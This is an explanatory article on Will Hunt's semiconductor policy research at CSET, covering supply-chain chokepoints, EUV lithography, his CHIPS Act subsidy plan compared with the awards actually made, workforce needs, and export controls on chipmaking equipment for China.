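# Will Hunt on semiconductor chokepoints and American chip manufacturing

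## Who is Will Hunt, and what is a semiconductor chokepoint?

Will Hunt is a researcher on semiconductor policy. Between 2020 and 2022 he wrote a series of reports on where the world makes its computer chips and what the United States should do about it. He worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies the security implications of new technologies. Throughout the reports, he proposes that the United States pay chipmakers to build advanced factories on American soil and act with its allies to keep the machines for such factories out of China.

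Hunt had earlier done policy research at the University of Oxford and at the AI Security Initiative, part of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. His CSET biography lists Deep Springs College, a BA from Yale, an MA from Berkeley and doctoral work there in political science. At CSET he was a research analyst for the semiconductor workforce and supply chain. CSET then lent him to the US Department of Commerce as special adviser for policy in its CHIPS office, which runs the federal subsidy programme for chip factories. By then he had published his own plan for spending the subsidies.

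Hunt wrote that plan, *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), alone. It recommends at least $23 billion in subsidies for the most advanced factories. He was also the sole author of his July 2021 testimony to Congress. He wrote most of his other work with colleagues: workforce studies with Remco Zwetsloot, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021) with Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson, *Preserving the Chokepoints* (2022) with Andre Barbe, and a 2022 primer with Owen Daniels. His general picture of the industry comes largely from other people at CSET. In his testimony, he cited a single report for almost every claim about which country led in which part of the supply chain.

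### The supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson write in that report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), that a single chip often requires more than 1,000 steps and crosses international borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. Research comes first, and private firms do most of it. American chip firms spent $39.8 billion on research in 2019, while Chinese firms spent $2.6 billion in 2018.

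In the design stage, engineers specify what the chip must do, draw a schematic of its electrical components, turn the schematic into a physical layout and check that it will work. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, which is too many to draw by hand. Designers therefore rely on specialised software, called electronic design automation (EDA), and license reusable blocks of design, called core IP, from other firms.

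Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab, which makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. One machine deposits a film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, to transfer the pattern to the photoresist. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film below, and other tools clean and flatten the surface. The cycle repeats for each layer, and a chip may have dozens. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on the chip. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, and in 2021 the newest generation in production was 5 nanometres.

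Assembly, testing and packaging come last. A firm cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, mounts each on a frame with wires, encloses it in a protective case and tests it. The work is labour-intensive and has the lowest barriers to entry in the chain.

Intel designs its chips and makes them in its own fabs. Nvidia and AMD only design chips, and they pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a fab that makes chips designed by other firms, and the leading one is TSMC of Taiwan.

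For 2019, Khan and colleagues estimated how much each segment added to the finished product's value and where the segment's firms were headquartered.

| Segment | Share of total value | Leaders, by firms' headquarters | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | 1.5% | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
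| Equipment for fabs | 14.9% | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Equipment for assembly and testing | 2.4% | Japan 44%, United States 23% | 9% |
| Design | 29.8% | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |
| Whole chain | 100% | United States 39%, South Korea 16%, Japan 14% | 6% |

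Counting by headquarters overstates how much chip fabrication takes place in the United States. American firms held a third of fabrication, but only about 10 percent of the world's fab capacity was in the country, as Khan (2021) notes in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Location matters in a blockade or an earthquake, and also for export controls. *Preserving the Chokepoints* points out that ordinary American controls typically do not stop an American firm from shipping equipment to China from a plant in a third country.

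### What makes a chokepoint

Khan and colleagues define chokepoints for China as items that advanced chip production requires, that only the United States and its allies make, and that Chinese firms have little or no ability to produce. Such an item gives a government leverage only if it is essential, few suppliers make it, the buyer would need years to replace it, and the countries where the suppliers are based are willing to withhold it together.

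Market share settles only one of these. In April 2021 Hunt and Zwetsloot answered a Commerce Department request for comments on supply chain risks. Their submission, published by CSET (2021), lists 13 technologies whose supply was concentrated in a single foreign country, which was Japan for seven of them. German firms had the whole market for the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, and Japanese firms had 88 percent of the market for wafer-handling tools.

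Few of those positions would give anyone much leverage over China. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses similar data from about 2021, Lin observes that crystal furnaces are relatively simple and low in value, so other countries could probably learn to build them. Several countries, including China, already make wafer handlers. American firms have a 96 percent share of design software, but software is easier to transfer than a machine, and China has built up a chip design industry despite that share.

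The political condition can fail even where the technology is very hard to copy. Two firms sold immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before the newest one. ASML of the Netherlands had 91 percent of the market by Lin's figures and Nikon of Japan had 9 percent, so a Dutch ban alone would leave China another seller. Khan argues that all the producing countries should impose a control together, and only on items China cannot make, or not at all, because a control by one country sends customers to its competitors. Few countries have to agree, since American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold over 90 percent of the equipment market according to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, but the same brief warns that their governments did not yet coordinate enforcement well and often granted licences for sales to China.

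### The EUV machine

The clearest case of a chokepoint is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sold. In *The Chip Choke Point*, De Chant (2021) explains that the machine drops microscopic beads of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where a laser hits each bead twice. The first pulse flattens the bead, and the second turns it into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air absorbs the light and no lens is transparent enough to focus it, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light to the wafer with 11 mirrors, each made of more than 100 layers polished to a precision measured in atoms.

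ASML spent more than 20 years and about 10 billion euros bringing the machine to market. Each one cost around $120 million and had over 100,000 components from roughly 5,000 suppliers, many of them the only makers of their part in the world. The German firm Zeiss supplied the mirrors. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* adds that the technology began in American national laboratories, largely with Intel's money. The Dutch monopoly therefore depends on other countries' inputs, and Khan recommends that the United States and Germany also control light sources, laser amplifiers and mirrors.

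Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine and might never do so. Hunt gave De Chant a reason: academic insights transfer fairly well, but "deep engineering knowhow" and the skill of making many pieces of equipment work together do not. Even after they had EUV machines, Samsung and TSMC needed years of trial and error before they could use them in production.

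The willingness of governments was the least certain part. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. American officials began lobbying the Dutch government almost immediately, and some months later they brought Japan into the talks to seek assurances that it wouldn't sell China next-generation lithography equipment either. In November 2019 news leaked that the Dutch had not renewed ASML's export licence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the sale if left to themselves.

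Whether a tool is essential also depends on the generation of chip. Mass production at 5 nanometres requires EUV. Khan estimated in 2021 that Chinese fabs could still reach 7 nanometres without it, and Lin notes that SMIC is widely reported to have since done so with the older DUV machines. Withholding EUV therefore limits how advanced Chinese fabs' chips can be, but doesn't stop the fabs from making less advanced ones.

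### Dependence in both directions

The United States itself depends on Taiwan for advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. In their 2021 comment, Hunt and Zwetsloot put Taiwan's share of logic chips below 10 nanometres at 92 percent and the American share at zero. They called this dependence the greatest risk on their list.

Hunt's 2022 report puts Taiwan's share of 5-nanometre logic capacity at about 85 percent. An appendix counts all logic capacity at 4 to 5 nanometres and puts Taiwan's share at 67 percent, or 360,000 of roughly 539,000 wafers per month. The main table labels the 85 percent as foundry capacity, so the difference may come from excluding the chips Samsung makes for itself. By either measure, Taiwan, an island about the size of Maryland, made most of the world's most advanced logic chips.

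Taiwan sits on a fault line. In September 1999 an earthquake cut power to Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of the island's chip industry, and shut it for six days. Memory-chip prices tripled. In 2021 a drought forced the government to take emergency measures to secure water for TSMC. Hunt considered a Chinese invasion the more serious danger, since it could permanently end trade with both Taiwan and China. Together, Taiwan and China had about 65 percent of the world's capacity for older logic chips and 43 percent of its capacity for DRAM, the working memory of computers.

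The United States and China are both vulnerable because the chip industry is so concentrated, but they face different risks. Taiwan is a partner with no wish to cut off its American customers, so the danger to the United States is that an accident or a war will interrupt supply, while the danger to China is that its suppliers will deliberately refuse to sell to it. Hunt thought China was unlikely to invade Taiwan to seize the fabs, partly because the United States and its allies could immediately stop supplying the tools and materials that fabs need. He did not take this as a guarantee of peace, since China wants Taiwan for other reasons. The equipment suppliers are exposed as well. Hunt and Zwetsloot singled out Japan because it dominates many key technologies and is close to China.

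In their 2022 primer for CSET, Daniels and Hunt recommend two aims for the United States. The first is to work with allies to prevent China from producing leading-edge chips, through export controls and monitoring of how buyers use chipmaking equipment. If China had unrestricted access to advanced chips, they argue, it could pursue AI and other computing in ways that threaten American and allied security. As long as China has to import these chips, exporters can refuse particular buyers. The second aim is to limit the risk to America's own chip supply by bringing chipmaking back, through subsidies to domestic and allied firms and lighter regulation.

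### The 2021 testimony

Hunt had already made both aims part of a wider programme in *Microelectronics* (2021), his testimony to a House intelligence subcommittee. By then Congress had authorised the CHIPS Act subsidies but not funded them. Hunt called the funding an immediate priority and "only a first step". He also wanted the United States to negotiate with China over limits on future subsidies, to avoid a race to the bottom. Six months later, in the 2022 report, he thought China was unlikely to agree to cut its support.

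The subsidies left gaps in research. Hunt pointed to computing's growing energy use and asked for public money for several kinds of energy-efficient hardware that might reach the market a decade or more later. He also asked for work on security features for specialised AI chips.

A larger part of the testimony is about workers. About 40 percent of the high-end semiconductor workforce in the United States was born abroad. Since 1990, the number of American-born students in the relevant graduate programmes had stayed flat, while the number of foreign-born students had more than doubled. Fellowships for American students would take years to help. For the near term, Hunt proposed a capped number of visas, "perhaps 1,000 per year", with a path to citizenship for Taiwanese and South Koreans with experience in the industry. He and Zwetsloot had warned in their comment that reshoring would be at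 high risk of failing if the supply of skilled workers did not grow with demand.

Openness to foreign talent carries a risk of research espionage, which Hunt described as rare but damaging. About 120,000 Chinese students were in American science and engineering programmes, and thousands of Chinese nationals worked at American chip firms. He asked for better use of publicly available information in visa screening. He also proposed a partnership between government and industry that would give researchers information, training and a government contact who would not punish them for asking questions. The existing federal effort worked mainly by attaching conditions to federal grants, which did not cover the vast majority of chip research because private firms pay for it.

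Hunt's final recommendations concern export controls. He wanted the United States and its allies to refuse licences by default for EUV and immersion lithography machines, photomasks, photoresists, and the software that advanced fabs need. The list is almost word for word Khan's, which Hunt cites. Khan had explained that the default matters because officers who judged applications case by case typically approved them. Hunt added that the intelligence agencies should prioritise mapping and monitoring the supply chain, especially equipment, so that the controls stay up to date as the technology and its suppliers change.

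## Which chip factories did Hunt want the United States to subsidise, and what was built?

When Hunt published his spending plan in January 2022, Congress had not yet funded the CHIPS Act. He expected about $39 billion for factories. A Senate bill reserved $2 billion of this for older kinds of chips, and his plan divides the other $37 billion. He cites an industry estimate that even $50 billion would raise the American share of world chip capacity only from 12 percent to 13 or 14 percent, so he wanted to concentrate the money on the few kinds of chips whose loss would hurt the country most.

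### Ranking the chips

Hunt compared eight kinds of chip. For each, he asked how much of the world's sales went to sensitive uses such as servers, cars and military equipment, how much production was concentrated in places at risk, and whether buyers could find substitutes if supply stopped.

Hunt's ranking took into account market size and ease of replacement as well as the share of sales that went to sensitive uses. In 2019 that share was about 25 percent for logic and 22 percent for DRAM, compared with 45 percent for discretes, which are simple single-function components. But logic and DRAM are much larger markets, and together they made up $48 billion of the $97 billion in sensitive sales. Discretes are also easy to make, and Japan and Europe could supply them if China did not. Hunt's measure of sensitivity is rough. He counts every server as sensitive, including those that run video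 games, and concedes in an endnote that this probably inflates the total.

Hunt put leading-edge logic first because Taiwan made most of it and faced both earthquakes and a possible invasion. DRAM came second. South Korea, where he thought the risk was moderate, had half of the capacity, but most of the rest was in Taiwan and China. Legacy logic came third because several allies also made large amounts of it. He proposed no subsidies for the other five kinds.

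Leading-edge logic is the first priority whether one uses Hunt's figure of 85 percent or 67 percent for Taiwan's share. His definition of the leading edge matters more than the choice between those figures. He left out Intel's best American fabs because they were about one generation behind TSMC's, as he acknowledges in an endnote. If one counts everything at 10 nanometres or finer, his table gives the United States 19 percent of world capacity instead of zero, although about a third of that was Intel capacity not yet in commercial production. This capacity would not have helped Nvidia or Apple in a crisis, because Intel used it only for its own chips.

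The shortage of 2021 was mainly a shortage of legacy chips, but Hunt argued that most of the money should still go to the newest chips because the United States was losing its chance to return to the leading edge. He estimated that attracting one leading-edge fab would cost $3-5 billion in subsidies, and about three times as much if the country waited ten years. Leading-edge fabs also become legacy fabs as they age. Some of the chips that carmakers lacked in 2021 came from lines that firms had built two decades earlier for the best computers of the day.

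### Where the $23 billion comes from

Hunt first estimated how much new capacity the world needs for each generation of leading-edge chips, or about every two years. TSMC had added capacity for about 250,000 wafers per month over four years, half at 7 nanometres and half at 5, or 125,000 per generation. Hunt assumed that TSMC made half of the world's leading-edge chips, so he doubled that figure to get 250,000 for 2021. He then assumed that demand would grow by 5 percent a year and that the United States would supply a quarter of it, and divided that share by the capacity of a typical fab to estimate how many fabs the country needed.

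| | 3 nm, from 2023 | 2 nm, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World demand, wafers per month | 276,000 | 303,000 |
| US demand (one quarter) | 69,000 | 76,000 |
| Fabs needed, at 35,000 wafers per month each | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Subsidy per fab | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Total subsidy | $10 billion | $13 billion |

The world figure is plausible. Hunt's separate table of existing fabs shows about 240,000 wafers per month at 4 to 5 nanometres in 2021, after conversion to the larger wafers that leading-edge fabs use. The American share of a quarter is less certain, because it is the country's share of spending on chips of all kinds. Hunt explains that it could be too high, because Americans probably buy more expensive chips than average and so may get fewer wafers for the same spending. It could also be too low, because they probably buy a larger share of leading-edge chips than of chips overall. If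 the true share were a third, the same calculation would give about $30 billion.

Hunt's figures for the cost of building a fab contain an error or an unstated assumption. He writes that the cost rises by 10 percent a year, but his figures go from $24 billion in 2023 to $32 billion in 2025, which is about 15 percent a year. At 10 percent, the 2025 fab would cost $29 billion. No endnote accounts for the difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the total, because he sets the subsidy at roughly a fifth of the cost, and a fifth of $29 billion still rounds to $6 billion.

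The $23 billion would meet American demand only until about 2027. Hunt calculated that the next generation could need more than $21 billion in addition. After the CHIPS Act passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) also expected that Congress would have to invest again to keep leading-edge production in the country.

Hunt had less information for estimating the DRAM subsidy. The smallest economical DRAM fab makes about 100,000 wafers per month, or 6 percent of world capacity. He started from the cost of a flash memory fab of that size, which implied a subsidy of $4 billion, and raised this to $5-10 billion because DRAM needs more sophisticated equipment. He suggested Micron, the only large American memory maker, as a possible recipient. The remaining $4-9 billion would pay for two to five legacy logic fabs, at up to about $1.7 billion each.

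### Dividing the fabs among three firms

Intel, Samsung and TSMC cannot quickly make one another's chips, so Hunt wanted to divide the four logic fabs in proportion to American demand for each firm's products. He counted about 265 million phones, tablets, computers, games consoles and servers sold in the United States in a year, and attributed 25 percent to Intel, 20 percent to Samsung and 55 percent to TSMC. Those shares of four fabs are 1.0, 0.8 and 2.2, which he rounded to one for Intel, one for Samsung and two for TSMC. Intel estimated its own share to be higher, but Hunt replied that giving Intel two fabs and TSMC only one would leave the United States dependent on Taiwan for half of its TSMC chips.

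Counting devices is a poor way to estimate demand for wafers because a server counts the same as a phone, although its chips are larger and much more expensive. The count also omits specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's, which TSMC makes, so it probably understates how much the United States relies on TSMC.

The split also conflicts with the timetable. Hunt's plan has two fabs at 3 nanometres and two at 2 nanometres, so at least one of the three firms has no fab in each generation. If TSMC and Intel get the 3-nanometre fabs, American buyers of Samsung's 3-nanometre chips have no domestic source. If TSMC and Samsung then get the 2-nanometre fabs, Intel's customers have none for that generation. The plan can therefore match total American demand in wafers without meeting demand for each firm's chips, although Hunt says it would meet both.

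One fab per firm in each generation would cost $33 billion at Hunt's prices. That would leave $4 billion of the $37 billion, which is too little for the DRAM fab. Smaller fabs would cost less in total, but he notes that they make each wafer more expensive. A firm could re-equip its fab for the next generation, but his calculation includes no money for that.

### The case against subsidies

Hunt and Lincicome (2022) took opposite sides in *Should the U.S. Government Subsidize Domestic Chip Production?*, published in The Wall Street Journal. Scott Lincicome, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that companies would build fabs in the United States without subsidies. Forecasts put private investment in American chip manufacturing at around $80 billion through 2024, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC had all announced projects. He added that companies that thought Taiwan too risky could pay for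 chips made elsewhere, and were already doing so.

Hunt argued that none of the plants under construction, apart from a few low-volume research lines, would be able to make leading-edge processors or DRAM when they opened. Decades of government support had made it cheaper to build in Taiwan and South Korea, and a subsidy would offset the difference. He also expected the subsidy to have lasting effects, since engineers and suppliers gather where advanced fabs already are.

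The dispute is about what the firms would have done without the money. In his report, Hunt accepted that if their plans did not depend on subsidies, the government should save the funds for later generations. He believed the plans did depend on subsidies and pointed out that Intel had threatened to abandon its new fabs, but this threat is weak evidence because Intel stood to receive the money.

A later working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research provides better evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the paper found that chip firms began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill, in anticipation of subsidies. Some of the investment that Lincicome regarded as independent of the subsidies may therefore have been a response to them. The hiring data do not show how many fabs the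 firms would have built without the subsidies.

Lincicome also doubted that the subsidies would work as insurance. He argued that subsidised fabs could not replace Taiwan's output after an invasion, which he considered a remote risk. He also expected them to open in 2025 at the earliest, and more likely in 2026 or 2027, which was roughly right. Hunt, however, wanted only to cover American demand rather than replace all of Taiwan's output, and he thought an invasion had become more likely.

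Lincicome also warned that subsidies would worsen a glut that analysts feared for 2023. Hunt replied that subsidies would change only where chipmakers built, not how much. The industry was in a downturn by early 2023, but demand then recovered strongly, and in March 2026 global chip sales were 79 percent higher by value than a year earlier.

Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, made a different objection when she testified beside Hunt in July 2021. She argued that chip production depends on thousands of suppliers, so subsidising one part of the chain protects weak firms from competition without securing the whole chain (Thomas, 2021, *House Hearing Airs Cases For and Against Semiconductor Funding Surge*). She preferred to build resilience against disruptions and security breaches. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association replied that the aim was to fill gaps, and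 that nobody was seeking self-sufficiency.

The location of packaging capacity supports part of Porter's objection. Borges, Deng and Heng, in *Innovation Lightbulb*, point out that East Asia had 81 percent of the capacity of specialist packaging and testing firms in 2021, so new American fabs may still have to send their chips there before anyone can use them. Hunt's report mentions the need for advanced packaging in the United States but does not budget for it.

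### Finding the workers

Hunt studied the chip workforce before he wrote about subsidies. In *The Chipmakers*, Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020) used census and other data to calculate that about 40 percent of high-skilled chip workers were foreign-born. Hunt later cited this figure to Congress but applied it to all chip workers. India was the most common country of origin among the foreign-born workers, followed by China. Hunt and Zwetsloot also explain that engineers learn much of their chipmaking skill on the job from experienced colleagues.

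In *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent*, Hunt (2022) estimated that his proposed fabs would need 27,000 workers, assuming 3,000 for each of the four advanced logic fabs and three legacy fabs, and 6,000 for the DRAM fab. To estimate how many would be foreign hires, he multiplied the expected job growth in each occupation by the share of its current workers who were non-citizens. For electrical and electronics engineers, that was 23.5 percent of 2,743 new jobs, or 645 people. Across all occupations, he estimated about 3,500 foreign hires.

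He considered this an underestimate because his data mixed fabs with makers of simpler electronic parts that employ fewer engineers. If half of the new electrical and industrial engineers came from abroad, those two occupations would need 2,660 foreign workers instead of 891. American universities could supply some of the 3,500, but new graduates need years of training from experienced engineers, many of whom would have to come from Taiwan and South Korea.

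Hunt proposed to Congress 1,000 visas a year, enough to cover 3,500 people in under four years, which is about as long as a fab can take to build and reach full capacity. He wanted a cap so that foreign chipmakers would choose their most valuable employees. In The Hill's *Want to secure U.S. supply chains?*, he and Zwetsloot also supported a House provision to exempt people with advanced science and engineering degrees in security-related industries from the limits on green cards. At the time, 1.4 million people were waiting for green cards. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to create a special visa for chipmakers.

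A labour shortage did delay the first large project, but it was a shortage of people to build the fab, and Hunt's estimate covered only those who would run the fabs. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough specialists to install equipment. Local construction unions objected when it proposed to bring workers from Taiwan, and the two sides did not reach an agreement until December.

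In *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) describe similar reports that a shortage of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience caused delays and cost overruns in Arizona and Ohio. They also cite an industry survey in which firms said engineers new to the field need one to two years of extra training. Hunt's concern about experienced engineers will therefore become more pressing as more fabs begin production.

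### Who received the money

Congress funded the programme in August 2022. CSET had recommended Hunt's order of priorities to the Commerce Department, and the department's goals, set out in NIST's *Vision for Success* (2023), broadly match it. The department wanted the United States to have, by 2030, at least two large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, high-volume DRAM production and more capacity for the older chips most vital to security. It added advanced packaging as a separate goal. The match does not prove that Hunt's work influenced the department, since the chip industry was asking for much the same, and his later post in the CHIPS office does not show that he shaped any award.

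By January 2025 the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, to 19 companies. About 59 percent of the award money went to leading-edge logic, 20 percent to leading-edge memory and 10 percent to current and older chips. Hunt had proposed 62 percent for logic. The middle column shows the amounts implied by his subsidy per fab, since he did not set sums for individual firms.

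| Firm | Implied by Hunt's plan | Final award, including loans |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Two logic fabs, about $11 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Intel | One logic fab, $5-6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Samsung | One logic fab, $5-6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Micron (memory) | One DRAM fab, $5-10 billion | $6.2 billion, later $6.4 billion |
| GlobalFoundries (legacy chips) | A share of $4-9 billion | $1.6 billion |
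| Texas Instruments (analog chips) | Nothing from the $37 billion | $1.6 billion |

TSMC's total evidently includes most of the loans, so it received less in grants than Hunt's plan implies, while Intel received more. The CHIPS Act also gave chipmakers a tax credit of 25 percent of their capital spending on fabs, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. Hunt had thought that subsidies of about a fifth of a fab's cost would be enough, and his calculation includes no tax credit. Samsung's award came to 12.8 percent of its planned investment before any credit. The government therefore paid considerably more per fab than Hunt had estimated, and it is hard to tell how much the grants achieved on their own.

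### The fabs in late 2026

Hunt's plan assumed production at 3 nanometres from 2023, but the department didn't announce its first final subsidy award until September 2024. By then Samsung, which had planned to start production in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, had postponed full-scale production to 2025, reportedly in part because it was waiting for funds.

TSMC has made the most progress. Its first Arizona fab is increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The fab is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). By Hunt's timetable, however, 4 nanometres stopped being the leading edge in 2023. The second fab is to make 3-nanometre chips in volume from the second half of 2027. TSMC first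 planned this for 2026, postponed it to as late as 2028, and then brought it forward because of demand for AI chips.

TSMC has also enlarged its plans far beyond the two fabs that Hunt proposed. In July 2026 it added $100 billion for Arizona, including at least four more 2-nanometre fabs, as TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports. On December 4 it began building its fifth fab there, four weeks before the deadline for starting construction to qualify for the tax credit. The fab is part of a plan that totals $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Borges and colleagues still expect American chip designers to depend on East Asian fabs for the foreseeable future.

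Intel has postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing its own needs and market demand. In July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Hunt had noted that Intel could not yet match its rivals' 3- and 5-nanometre chips, but he based his proposal for an Intel fab on existing American demand for its processors and did not consider whether it could win customers from TSMC.

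In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in exchange for 9.9 percent of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. The department normally pays awards as a firm completes agreed stages of construction. The deal dropped those conditions for Intel's factory award, so the government gave up its main way to make the company build on schedule. The government can buy another 5 percent if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its manufacturing business, which is meant to discourage a sale. Lincicome had warned that subsidies could make American chipmakers dependent on federal help, and Intel is now the clearest example.

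Micron's first fab in New York will open in 2030 instead of 2028. Hunt wanted a DRAM fab as protection against a war or disaster in East Asia, but the 2026 memory shortage came from AI data centres buying up supply. In January an industry executive expected it to last through 2027, so the New York fab will probably open too late to ease it.

The same demand is affecting legacy chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that TSMC plans to make fewer of them so it can make more leading-edge chips, and that other large chipmakers have signalled similar cuts. It suggests that Congress consider further support for legacy chips, which Hunt ranked last among the chips to subsidise and which received about a tenth of the award money.

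## Can export controls keep China dependent on foreign chipmaking equipment?

New fabs in Arizona make the United States less dependent on Taiwan but do not affect what China can make for itself. To limit that, Hunt relied on export controls on chipmaking equipment, which work only while Chinese toolmakers cannot build the machines themselves. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which Hunt, Khan and Peterson published with CSET in March 2021, examines what could enable them to do so.

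They found serious weaknesses in almost every kind of Chinese equipment, especially lithography and the tools that measure chips and inspect them for defects. The leading American, Japanese and Dutch firms had patents and teams of engineers that a newcomer would struggle to match. Even so, the three authors thought a country with China's money and determination could catch up, and identified five things that would help it.

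### Five ways to catch up

The first is components, since toolmakers buy many complex parts from other firms and assemble them. If only finished machines were banned, a Chinese firm could import the light source for a lithography machine and concentrate on the rest. Chinese firms were already trying to make lithography components themselves, which is expensive and takes years. Hunt and his colleagues wanted the allies to control components as well as machines, so that Chinese firms could not avoid this work by importing the parts. Their examples were the EUV components that Khan had also listed and the light sources of the older immersion machines. They also asked the US government to find out which other components were chokepoints.

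The second is subsidies. The authors expected the Chinese government to give its toolmakers billions of dollars over five years, probably more than such a young industry could use efficiently. They recommended studying the subsidies and challenging any that broke World Trade Organization rules. They also suggested the allies could consider relaxing export controls if China cut its subsidies. This would be a poor trade by the report's own reasoning, since China had plenty of money but lacked the machines and parts that the controls withheld.

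Chinese firms can also copy foreign designs by taking machines apart or stealing documents. The report proposed tighter controls on technical data. It also proposed controls on advanced machines, especially those that no Chinese buyer had yet acquired, so that firms could not get them and take them apart.

Engineers' know-how is harder to control because it is in their heads. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment makers outside China. Few returned, but those who did often got top jobs. Under the American "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States counts as exporting it to the employee's home country, so the employer may need a licence. Hunt, Khan and Peterson recommended more exemptions and faster licensing so that these engineers would stay and work for American firms.

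A Chinese investor can acquire designs and know-how by buying a foreign company, so the report also asked the allies to coordinate their screening of foreign investments. For example, the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town bought Mattson Technology, an American toolmaker, in 2016. By 2024 Mattson was the world's leading supplier of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist from wafers, according to a later analysis by CSET.

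The last of the five is cooperation between toolmakers and fabs. A new machine needs years of testing in a working fab before it is fast and reliable enough for mass production. Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to test their machines, while established firms got feedback and revenue from the world's best fabs. The report recommended public investment in research and training to help American and allied firms stay ahead.

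This would not stop Chinese fabs from working with Chinese toolmakers, and export controls give them a strong reason to do so. A fab has little incentive to test an inferior domestic machine when it can buy the best foreign one, but it may have no choice if it can't. The policy that the authors recommended against copying could therefore encourage the cooperation that Chinese toolmakers lacked.

### The case against acting alone

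In *Preserving the Chokepoints* (CSET, 2022), Barbe and Hunt considered a different risk, that export controls would drive American toolmakers abroad. They used company filings to measure how much of the firms' floor space was overseas and United Nations trade data to see which countries exported equipment.

Between 2005 and 2020, the overseas share of floor space rose from 13 to 40 percent at Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, and from 0 to 67 percent at KLA, the third largest. Lam Research, the second largest, did not publish the figures, but it had built its largest plant in Malaysia. The trade data show a much smaller shift. Most equipment exports still came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and Singapore's exports grew no faster than the world total.

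Both measures have limits. Floor space is a poor guide to output, and two firms do not represent the whole industry. The trade data omit domestic sales and some kinds of equipment, so they understate production in the United States and Japan, which both have their own fabs. The data may also lag several years behind new investment. Barbe and Hunt concluded that firms were moving some production abroad but keeping most of it in the three countries.

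Export controls had not caused this movement. In public statements, the firms cited acquisitions, skilled workers, government support and the need to be near customers in East Asia, which arose partly because the machines are large and expensive to ship. KLA's founder recalled that other countries had offered better tax incentives than Israel, but that Israel's engineers were far better. The brief acknowledges that firms might not admit to avoiding export controls. But the three largest American toolmakers had all told investors that they could, if necessary, supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their factories abroad.

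A central argument against unilateral controls is that firms can supply China from factories abroad. If the United States alone requires a licence for a machine that an American firm makes in both Texas and Singapore, the firm can fill its Chinese orders from Singapore, because ordinary American controls typically do not apply there. China still gets the machine, while the United States loses production and some of its future leverage.

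The foreign direct product rule can close this route by extending American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States had already used it to stop foreign chipmakers that relied on American equipment from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Barbe and Hunt accepted that the rule works in the short run. But over time it encourages firms to replace American parts and software, because the rule does not cover machines without American technology.

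If all the producing countries impose the same control, a firm gains nothing by moving from one to another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing forum for agreeing on such controls, has 42 members, including Russia, and is too slow. Barbe and Hunt therefore called for a smaller group that would include Japan and the Netherlands. They also wanted Congress to fund the CHIPS Act, because new American fabs would draw toolmakers back to the United States.

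A small group of countries would not fully solve the problem. Malaysia, where Lam has its largest plant, is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and does not coordinate closely with it. Unless Malaysia joined the new group, the United States would still need the foreign direct product rule to control what Lam shipped from there.

### The controls of 2019 to 2024

Until 2019 the United States put few restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and American exports of this equipment to China doubled between 2014 and 2019. In 2018 firms filed only seven licence applications, and the government approved all of them. In December 2020 the Commerce Department blacklisted SMIC, but it refused licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Many machines can make both newer and older chips, so SMIC could still buy them.

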